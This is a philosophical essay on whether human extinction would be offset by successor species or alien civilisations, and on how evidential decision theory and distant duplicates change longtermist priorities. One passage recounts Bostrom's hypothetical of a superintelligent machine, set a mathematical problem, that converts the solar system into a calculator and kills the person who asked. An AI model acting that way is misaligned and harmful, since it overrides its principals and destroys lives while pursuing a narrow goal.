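Whether that is enough time depends on how lucky our own evolution was. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life requires one or more "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) explains that, on this view, intelligent life is very rare even where conditions are favourable.

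But a successor species wouldn't have to repeat every step. If a disease killed only humans, the Earth would still have complex cells, animals and large brains. The chance of replacement would then depend on how hard the last step was, from clever animals to a species with technology. If that step takes 200 million years on average, the chance that it happens again within a billion years is over 99%. If it takes 20 billion years on average, the chance is about 5%. Knowing that it happened once hardly helps us decide between these figures, because we could ask the question only on a planet where it had happened.

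Other species provide better evidence, but it is mixed. Crows, octopuses and apes all solve problems and use tools, and they inherited little of this ability from their last common ancestor, so cleverness seems to evolve fairly easily. Language and technology may not, since Australia's mammals evolved largely apart from the rest for more than thirty million years without producing a species that farmed or built.

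*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes Carter's assumptions by looking at how life and the Earth's surface changed together. Large animals, for example, could not appear until the air contained enough oxygen. If a step in evolution took a long time because the planet was not yet suitable for it, the delay doesn't show that the step was improbable. The paper concludes that something like humans was a more predictable result than the hard-steps model implies, though it doesn't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable.

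A successor that did arise could recover much of what we had lost. If it set out 100 million years from now, the distance it could reach would shrink from 16.7 to about 16.6 billion light-years, and the volume of the affectable region would fall by about 2%. A delay of a billion years would reduce it by about 16%. A civilisation that never leaves Earth would lose a larger share. If the planet stays habitable for a billion years, a delay of 100 million years would take up a tenth of that time.

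So the cause of our extinction matters. A virus that infected only humans would leave chimpanzees alive. Bostrom describes self-replicating machines the size of bacteria that could consume the whole biosphere, leaving nothing for evolution to work with. If intelligence is likely to return, disasters that destroy the biosphere are much worse than those that kill only us.

### Is anyone else out there?

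People often estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, and how long civilisations last. Sandberg and colleagues argue that using a single best guess for each factor makes an empty galaxy look far more surprising than it is.

They illustrate this with nine factors, each of which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy with 100 billion stars, we should expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, we get an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because several factors can be low at once.

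Using realistic uncertainties, Sandberg and colleagues estimate a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before considering astronomers' observations. Accounting for the failure to detect other civilisations raises these estimates to 53–99.6% and 39–85%. The estimates are highest if we assume that civilisations would spread between the stars, because none seems to have settled near us.

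If we are alone in the observable universe, no existing civilisation will take our place here. So even if any aliens that exist would use all of our space, they would on average replace between 15% and 61% of our use of it. These figures leave out civilisations that haven't arisen yet, and there may be many.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, start from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared early. If intelligent life requires *n* hard steps, the chance that a planet has produced it by a given age rises with the *n*th power of that age. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear in the far future, on very old planets. Under most of the assumptions that Hanson and colleagues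 consider, over 99% of advanced life should arise after today.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that humanity appeared early in the universe's history because there is a deadline. Some civilisations, which the paper calls "grabby", expand fast, visibly change the space they control, and prevent others like us from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours has to appear early, while there is still empty space.

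Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three numbers. They take *n* from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as a typical starting date for one. They infer that these civilisations expand very fast, because slower ones would fill areas of our sky much larger than the full Moon, and we see none. Hardly anyone would see a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light before it reached them.

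From these numbers they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years if we expanded too. If we stayed at home or died out, these civilisations would take roughly twice as long to get here, because they would have to cover the whole distance themselves. In this model, others would eventually use nearly all the space we left empty.

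The newer estimates of Earth's future weaken one part of the argument. If *n* hard steps have succeeded on a planet, they tend to divide its habitable period into *n* + 1 roughly equal parts, including the time left at the end. Hanson and colleagues assumed that complex life on Earth had 1.1 billion years left out of 5.4 billion, which suggests about four steps. If it has 1.84 billion left, the same calculation suggests only about two. With fewer than three steps, we might not be early, provided no planet stays suitable for advanced life for more than 50 billion years. But life also appeared soon after Earth became habitable, which by the same reasoning suggests a dozen steps or more, so a single planet's history can't settle the number.

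Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out hard steps and supposes that galaxies launch self-spreading technology at a constant rate, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At a tenth of the speed of light, the technology fills half the universe by today if launches are more common than about one per million galaxies. Near the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough, because technology that spreads ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume.

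The filled fraction is 1 − e^(−X), where X is the average number of launches that could have reached a galaxy by now. Half the universe is full when X is about 0.7. If launches were ten times rarer, only 7% would be full, and if they were ten times more common, 99.9% would be. The universe is therefore about half full only if the launch rate falls within a narrow range. Sandberg and colleagues' uncertainty about how often life originates spans dozens of powers of ten, so it would be quite a coincidence if the true rate fell in that range.

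Hanson and colleagues can reply that it is no coincidence. In their model, the chance of new civilisations keeps rising, so the universe always fills in the end, and most grabby civilisations start while it is filling. But if life is so rare that suitable stars burn out first, much of space will stay empty for ever. The model shows what to expect if grabby civilisations are common enough to meet, but it gives much weaker evidence that they are that common.

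### How much would replacement recover?

Let *r* be the share of the space we would have used that others would take if we died out, and let W be the value they would create if they had all of it. The value they would create in our place is then rW, and the loss from our extinction is

V − rW.

| Value others would create with all the space (W) | Loss if r = 0.1 | Loss if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As much as we would (V) | 0.9V | 0.2V |
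| Half as much | 0.95V | 0.6V |
| Nothing | V | V |
| Harm equal to half the good we would do (−V/2) | 1.05V | 1.4V |

If V is a quadrillion lives, a loss of 0.2V is 200 trillion lives, or about 25,000 times the number of people alive today. So on a totalist view, replacement could make extinction several times less bad, but the loss would still be enormous.

The value of *r* depends partly on decision theory. Suppose an empty universe and a crowded one are equally likely. In the empty one, our future is worth 100 and nobody would replace us. In the crowded one, our share of space is worth only 20, and strangers would take 90% of it if we were gone. For someone who counts only what she causes, most of the value at stake is in the empty universe, and others would recover 15% of the total. But suppose the crowded universe contains twenty times as many duplicates of her as the empty one, each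 surrounded by unrelated strangers. If she counts her duplicates' choices along with her own, most of the value at stake is in the crowded universe, and others would recover 72% of the total.

W is harder to estimate. It could be lower than V even if we have no grounds for thinking ourselves better than the average civilisation, because the civilisations that take the most space are those that spread fastest, and they may not be the kindest or even conscious. Kipping's calculation also applies to machines that copy themselves without any purpose. If such machines filled the galaxies we had left unsettled, *r* would be close to 1 but W might be zero, in which case nothing of value would have replaced us.

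We can also influence what our descendants do, but not what aliens do. This is a reason to think V could become larger than W if people use that influence well, but it isn't evidence that V is already larger.

### Extinction compared with a bad civilisation that spreads

Another civilisation could settle the space left empty by human extinction, but not if a bad human civilisation had already spread through it. Suppose that a good human future is worth 100 and a bad one nothing, and that humanity has a 60% chance of a good future if it survives. Surviving is then worth 60 on average. Suppose that *W* is also 60. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (60 − 60*r*), which is 0.54 if *r* is 0.1 and 0.12 if *r* is 0.8. If humanity is almost certain to survive, raising the chance that its future is good by one percentage point adds about 1 in both cases. That is about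 twice as valuable as a one-point increase in the chance of survival if *r* is 0.1, and about eight times as valuable if *r* is 0.8.

The contrast is greater if a bad future contains more suffering than happiness. If it is worth −50 and *r* is 0.8, others create 48 after extinction, whereas the bad civilisation produces −50 and prevents them from creating anything. Extinction is then the better outcome, even counting the early deaths of everyone alive today, who are very few compared with the people of a long future. But this compares two settled outcomes. While humanity's future is undecided, survival keeps open the chance of a good one, and people can still change course.

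Existential catastrophes include many bad futures besides extinction, so replacement changes how existential risks rank against each other. Bostrom calls sudden extinction a "bang". In a "crunch", people survive but never develop much further, and if they stay on Earth, the rest of space remains open to others. In a "shriek", our successors achieve only a narrow part of what would have been desirable, and in a "whimper", they gradually lose what we value. In both cases, they could still settle the galaxy. Replacement therefore lowers the stakes of bangs and crunches, but not of shrieks or whimpers that spread through space.

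Some extinctions combine both dangers. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. If such a machine spread to other stars, humanity would be extinct and nobody else could use the space. A pandemic that killed everyone would cause a loss of V − rW, but the machine would cause a loss of all of V if what it built had no value.

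*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the research group Forethought, disputes "Maxipok", Bostrom's principle that people who want to do the most good should concentrate on reducing existential risk. It argues that many actions could substantially improve the long-term future in other ways. According to Forethought's shorter essay, *Against Maxipok*, the principle depends largely on futures falling into two sharply separate groups, very good and very bad. The essay measures each future by the difference that life from Earth makes to the value of the universe.

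Replacement makes two such groups less likely. Suppose others would create 48 units of value if we went extinct. A human future worth 100 would then be 52 better than extinction, but a mediocre one worth 50 would be only 2 better. Raising the mediocre future to 100 would add 50, so it would matter about as much as preventing extinction, which could add at most 52.

These comparisons assume that a percentage point is equally easy to gain either way, which may not be true. A vaccine either stops a pandemic or doesn't, whereas later generations can abandon whatever values we try to pass on. For this reason, Tomasik discounted efforts to pass on values by a factor of 100. With the same discount here, preventing extinction would again be the better choice unless *r* were above about 98%. The discount should be much smaller for decisions that later generations can't reverse, such as which goals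 to give a machine that will outlast its makers.

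## Deciding alongside duplicates and under cosmological uncertainty

Our extinction matters less if other civilisations would use the space we left empty. Duplicates of us too far away to use that space may make our choices matter more. People who reason exactly as you do will probably choose as you do, so if you take a risk with humanity's survival, many other civilisations are probably taking it too. Under evidential decision theory, what happens to all of them counts when you evaluate your choice.

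### What one choice reveals about others

Knobe and colleagues set this kind of evidence aside in their case of the novelist, because his choice has no causal effect on his duplicates. It may seem odd that it could be evidence about them at all. According to Knutzen, physical laws fix how often duplicates choose each way. But we don't know what that share is, and our own choice is a clue. Suppose that either 90% or 10% of civilisations exactly like ours will postpone a dangerous experiment, and we think these equally likely. If we postpone it, the probability that the true share is 90% rises to 0.9, and the share we should expect is

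0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%.

If we go ahead, the expected share is 18%. With a million duplicates, the difference is 640,000 civilisations. If we already knew the exact share, we would learn nothing more about it from our choice, so an evidential decision theorist would have no extra reason to postpone the experiment.

In an online discussion about infinitely many worlds, one participant said he would give much more to save the last fifty pandas than to save fifty out of 100,000. For the same reason, he thought saving the last eight billion humans was more important than saving eight billion out of infinitely many. Someone replied that he would be saving eight billion people in every world where the same decision is made. The first participant answered that other humans would still be safe whatever he did, so he wouldn't be preventing the extinction of humanity as a whole.

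Which of them is right depends on what one values. The reply greatly raises the stakes for someone who adds up lives and accepts evidential decision theory, but it changes nothing for someone who wants humanity to exist somewhere, because some civilisations survive either way.

### When duplicates change the ranking

Higher stakes needn't change what we should do. If one act does 10 units of good and another does 5, then a thousand duplicates making the same choice would do 10,000 or 5,000, and the first act is still better. Vinding makes the same point about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

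Duplicates can change the ranking of two options if they multiply only one side of the comparison. Suppose a woman could leave a comfortable job to work on preventing pandemics. She values her own comfort at 100 and the benefit to others at 10, so she stays. If a thousand duplicates will do as she does, the benefit is 10,000, and she should leave if the only comfort she counts is her own. If she is impartial, she must also count her duplicates' comfort, which brings the total loss to 100,000, and she should stay.

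Duplicates can change how even an impartial person ranks her options if she dislikes risk. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) compares rescuing one person from drowning for certain with spinning a 37-number roulette wheel, where one number saves 38 people and the rest save nobody. The wheel saves slightly more people on average (about 1.03 instead of 1), but a cautious person will prefer the certain rescue. We can represent her caution by scoring each outcome as the square root of the number of people saved.

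| People facing the choice | Score for certain rescues | Expected score for the wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.9 |

With a thousand wheels, good and bad luck mostly even out, so the option with the higher average is preferred. The number of wheels needed for this depends on the kind of caution. Wilkinson says a thousand is also enough for a rule that squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, but that rule needs about 17,000. He argues that an evidential decision theorist with infinitely many duplicates has to be risk-neutral in moral decisions, however cautious she is by temperament.

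This matters for extinction because some people would rather help those alive now than pay for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk that will almost certainly make no difference. If enough duplicates pay for the same reduction, some of them will almost certainly save their civilisations.

Luck evens out across duplicates only if their results are mostly independent. Wilkinson expects that we can learn less about our own results from those of people further away. That is true of roulette wheels, but not of dangers that depend on the laws of nature. If we don't know whether an experiment would destroy a planet, it may destroy either every planet where somebody tries it or none. Having more duplicates doesn't spread this risk, so a cautious person still has a reason to avoid it.

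### The Evidentialist's Wager

In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that altruists should usually follow evidential decision theory even if they think it is probably false. If they are right, duplicates may often matter to altruists' decisions, even though causal decision theory has more supporters.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected you to take only B. Otherwise it is empty. According to the evidential theory, taking only B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8 in favour of B alone. According to the causal theory, taking both saves exactly one more life than taking only B, whatever is in B.

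Suppose you have only 1% confidence in the evidential theory. Weighted by confidence, it favours B alone by 0.088 lives and the causal theory favours both boxes by 0.99, so you should take both. Now suppose that *n* other people face similar boxes, and that each is one percentage point more likely to take only B if you do. Taking only B is then better if

0.01 × 8.8 × (1 + 0.01*n*) > 0.99,

which is true when *n* is more than 1,025. The causal side stays the same because you cause nothing that happens with other people's boxes. MacAskill and colleagues consider this number modest, since the Earth alone could support 10^16 future lives.

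The calculation assumes that we should hedge between decision theories instead of following the one we find most plausible. MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with a case where box A is certainly empty. Taking only B is then just as good as taking both according to the causal theory, and much better according to the evidential theory, so even someone who is 90% sure of the causal theory has nothing to lose by taking only B. They also imagine a time machine delivering a book from the year 10,000 that settles which theory is correct. With lives at stake, it would be reckless not to pay $5 for the book, even though doing so would be a waste of money by the standards of either theory alone.

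Hedging also requires a common scale for the stakes. It's hard to find one for a utilitarian and someone who believes in absolute rights, but the two decision theories can assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use.

A serious objection is that we may also be unsure whether to hedge. We then need a further theory to handle that uncertainty, another to handle our uncertainty about that theory, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this regress is a major challenge, and they assume it has a solution.

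Another objection is that some of the people who choose as you do may have opposite values. MacAskill and colleagues describe an evil twin who always makes the same choice as you but gives his winnings to a harmful charity. One of your boxes may contain $20,000 for a good charity, and the other contains a guaranteed $10,000. The twin plays for half those amounts. Including him reduces the evidential stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000.

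They reply that among vast numbers of people, it would be a striking coincidence if good and evil twins cancelled out. But if you think good twins are as likely to outnumber evil ones as the reverse, the *expected* stakes still cancel, however large the real imbalance is. You need some reason to expect more good twins. One is that you know of at least one person who reasons like you and has your values, namely yourself. Another is that creatures shaped by evolution probably tend to prefer happiness to suffering. In the case of extinction, an evil twin would be a civilisation that thinks as we do but whose survival would make things worse. Exact duplicates of our civilisation are unlikely to be like that unless ours is too.

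If there are infinitely many duplicates, infinitely many people get the cure whichever way you choose. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the expected value within larger and larger regions centred on you. As the region expands, the evidential stakes grow without limit and the causal stakes don't, so any nonzero confidence in the evidential theory is enough for the wager to succeed. But this method can give a different answer if we rearrange the same people in space without changing how well anybody's life goes. They conclude only that the wager probably succeeds for those who want to avoid saying that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared.

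### Cooperating with distant strangers

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld extends the argument from duplicates who want roughly what we want to people who think like us but have different goals. He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other player and keeping $5. Whatever the others do, each player earns more by keeping the $5. But if everyone keeps it, they get only $5 each, whereas if everyone gives, they get $38 each. If the players reason alike, one player's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too.

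Oesterheld thinks distant civilisations may be in a similar position. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering, and her world has little suffering left. She can either reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help create a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 to people elsewhere who value those things. Elsewhere, an art lover whose world is already full of art can prevent a great deal of suffering with little effort. If their choices are correlated, each has a reason to help the other, even though they will never meet.

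This gives some people a new reason to prevent extinction. Someone who thinks an empty planet would be no loss might still protect humanity's future for the sake of distant people who value it, in the hope that they make similar concessions to her. Oesterheld recommends that everyone who cooperates in this way act on the same weighted combination of all their values. In practice, he favours moral pluralism, reflection, and ordinary cooperation on Earth, and wants to ensure our wiser descendants take up the idea.

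The scheme works only if the strangers care about what happens in our part of the universe and we can guess what they want. It also depends on whose choices correlate with ours. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that we should plausibly expect a much stronger correlation with people who share our values than with people who don't.

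Suppose that if you are generous, people who share your values are 30 percentage points more likely to be generous, and people with different values are 0.1 points more likely. Among a thousand people in each group, 300 more people on your side each give up 1 unit, and one more person on the other side gives your side 100. Your side loses 200 units overall. With these amounts, your side gains from cooperation only if your correlation with the other side is more than a hundredth as strong as your correlation with your own, and nobody has measured either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on this kind of cooperation says the topic isn't currently one of the institute's priorities.

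### Two wagers about cosmology

We don't know whether duplicates exist. Suppose you accept Knutzen's argument that if every history occurs, nothing we do makes the universe better, but you think history may happen only once. You could then reason that you should act as if it does, because your choices matter if history happens once and you lose nothing by assuming so if it doesn't. This wager resembles the case of the empty box, and it works even if you think a single history is very unlikely.

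However, it works only if every option has exactly the same value when every history occurs. If those values are undefined, the expected value of each option is undefined too, and the single-history worlds can't determine which option is better.

An evidential decision theorist can make the opposite wager. If every history occurs, infinitely many civilisations choose as we do, so infinitely more is at stake than if history happens once. She will therefore base her decision on the possibility that duplicates exist, even if she thinks it is unlikely.

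The two wagers recommend the same act if preventing extinction is best in both cosmologies, but they conflict if each cosmology has a different best act. Suppose a donor can pay for work that prevents extinction or for work that makes the future better if we survive. If history happens once, preventing extinction is worth 10 and improving the future is worth 5. Suppose that if every history occurs, neighbouring civilisations are also common and would use most of the space we left empty. Preventing extinction is then worth 2 for each civilisation that chooses it, and improving the future is still worth 5. The donor gives each cosmology a 50% chance. To keep the numbers finite, suppose that if every history occurs, a thousand civilisations, including ours, make the same choice.

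| What counts if every history occurs | Preventing extinction | Improving the future |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 |
| Only our own region | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 |
| All thousand civilisations | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,005 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,502.5 |

Changing the 50% hardly affects what someone who accepts either wager should do. If she thinks nothing matters when every history occurs, she should prevent extinction even if she gives a single history only a 1% chance. If she counts all thousand civilisations, she should improve the future even if she gives the cosmology that contains them only a 1% chance, since the total is then about 55 for improving the future and 30 for preventing extinction. New measurements of space would matter most to someone who counts only our own region, because she should switch to improving the future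 once she is more than 62.5% sure that every history occurs.

The wager on a single history is also the more fragile of the two. Suppose the donor is 90% sure that nothing matters if every history occurs, but gives a 10% chance to the view that all thousand civilisations count. The totals are then 105 for preventing extinction and 252.5 for improving the future. She would still prefer to prevent extinction only if she gave the view that all civilisations count less than a one in 600 chance, or no chance at all if there were infinitely many civilisations.

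The usual objection to wagers on enormous stakes is that they let our decisions depend entirely on tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of avoiding this has a drawback. Suppose a series of bets starts with a certain prize, and each later bet is 1% less likely to pay than the one before but pays ten times as much. Each bet seems better than the last, yet after a thousand steps the chance of winning is about 0.004%. You can accept the final bet in place of the certain prize, which is reckless. You can refuse some step, giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or you can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

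But the probability of an infinite universe isn't tiny, and Wilkinson suggests that it may be more than a half. Someone who ignores very small probabilities could therefore still have to take duplicates seriously, unless she also thinks evidential decision theory is very unlikely to be true.

### How macrostrategy has dealt with these assumptions

Macrostrategy is the study of how present actions shape the very long run. Bostrom, who did much to establish the field, calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would require a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment. The existence of duplicates might be one. But a later consideration can reverse an earlier one. If three are still undiscovered, and each has an independent 30% chance of reversing our view about whether some policy is good, there is only a 53% chance that we would end up with our present view. We also don't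 know how many remain, so it is unclear how far we should trust the latest one.

In a later paper about what he calls the "cosmic host", Bostrom suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may have norms that apply to newcomers like us. He thinks we may have moral and self-interested reasons to build artificial intelligence that respects those norms, and that it could be arrogant to insist that human norms prevail. On this view, it matters how our successors would treat other beings, as well as whether we have successors at all. But nobody has observed such a host, and different hosts might want opposite things. Until we know more, the idea is a better reason for general humility than for any particular policy.

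In *The Precipice*, Ord describes humanity's potential in terms of the affectable universe. Tarsney and Wilkinson's work supports considering only this region for people who count only what they cause, as long as their predictable effects are finite. Knutzen can accept this restriction too. An evidential decision theorist will object that it leaves out nearly everything at stake. Someone who doubts current physics may add that the affectable region could be much larger than we think.

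In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai deliberately considers what lies outside that region. "Astronomical waste" is Bostrom's name for the huge number of good lives that would never exist if we failed to settle space. Dai asks whether total utilitarians should care about something even larger. For example, if we live in a simulation, our descendants might escape into a richer universe outside it, or the inhabitants of that universe might deliberately bring them out.

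One objection is that the answer depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose there is a 90% chance that influencing the larger universe matters a thousand times as much as influencing ours, and a 10% chance that they matter equally. If we fix the value of influencing our universe at 1, influencing the larger one is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1 = 900.1 on average. If we instead fix the value of influencing the larger universe at 1, influencing ours is worth 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009 on average, so the larger one matters only about ten times as much. This problem arises when we are unsure how much additional lives matter. If we are unsure only how many lives each universe could hold, we can avoid it by using a life as the unit.

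Carlsmith uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of following philosophical arguments to riding a "train to crazy town". Some people get off before longtermism because it seems too strange, while longtermists stay on. Carlsmith thinks the same style of reasoning leads further, and that in some places our theories stop giving answers. He concludes that we should aim for a wise, mature civilisation that can work out what to do about infinite value and similar problems.

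That is a good reason to prevent extinction while we remain uncertain, since an extinct civilisation can't resolve its uncertainty. It also restores roughly the priority longtermists started with, which should make them check the argument carefully. A civilisation could survive without becoming wise, or become wise too late to reverse its mistakes. The donor in the table also can't use this advice to decide how to divide her money, because a wise civilisation has to both survive and turn out well.

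Waiting until we know more creates a further problem under evidential decision theory. In the giving game, if you saw the other nineteen answers before sending your own, your choice would no longer be evidence about theirs, and you would keep the $5. A civilisation that learned exactly what its duplicates do could likewise lose its reason to cooperate. Oesterheld's remedy is "updateless" reasoning, which means following the policy you would have chosen before learning the others' answers.
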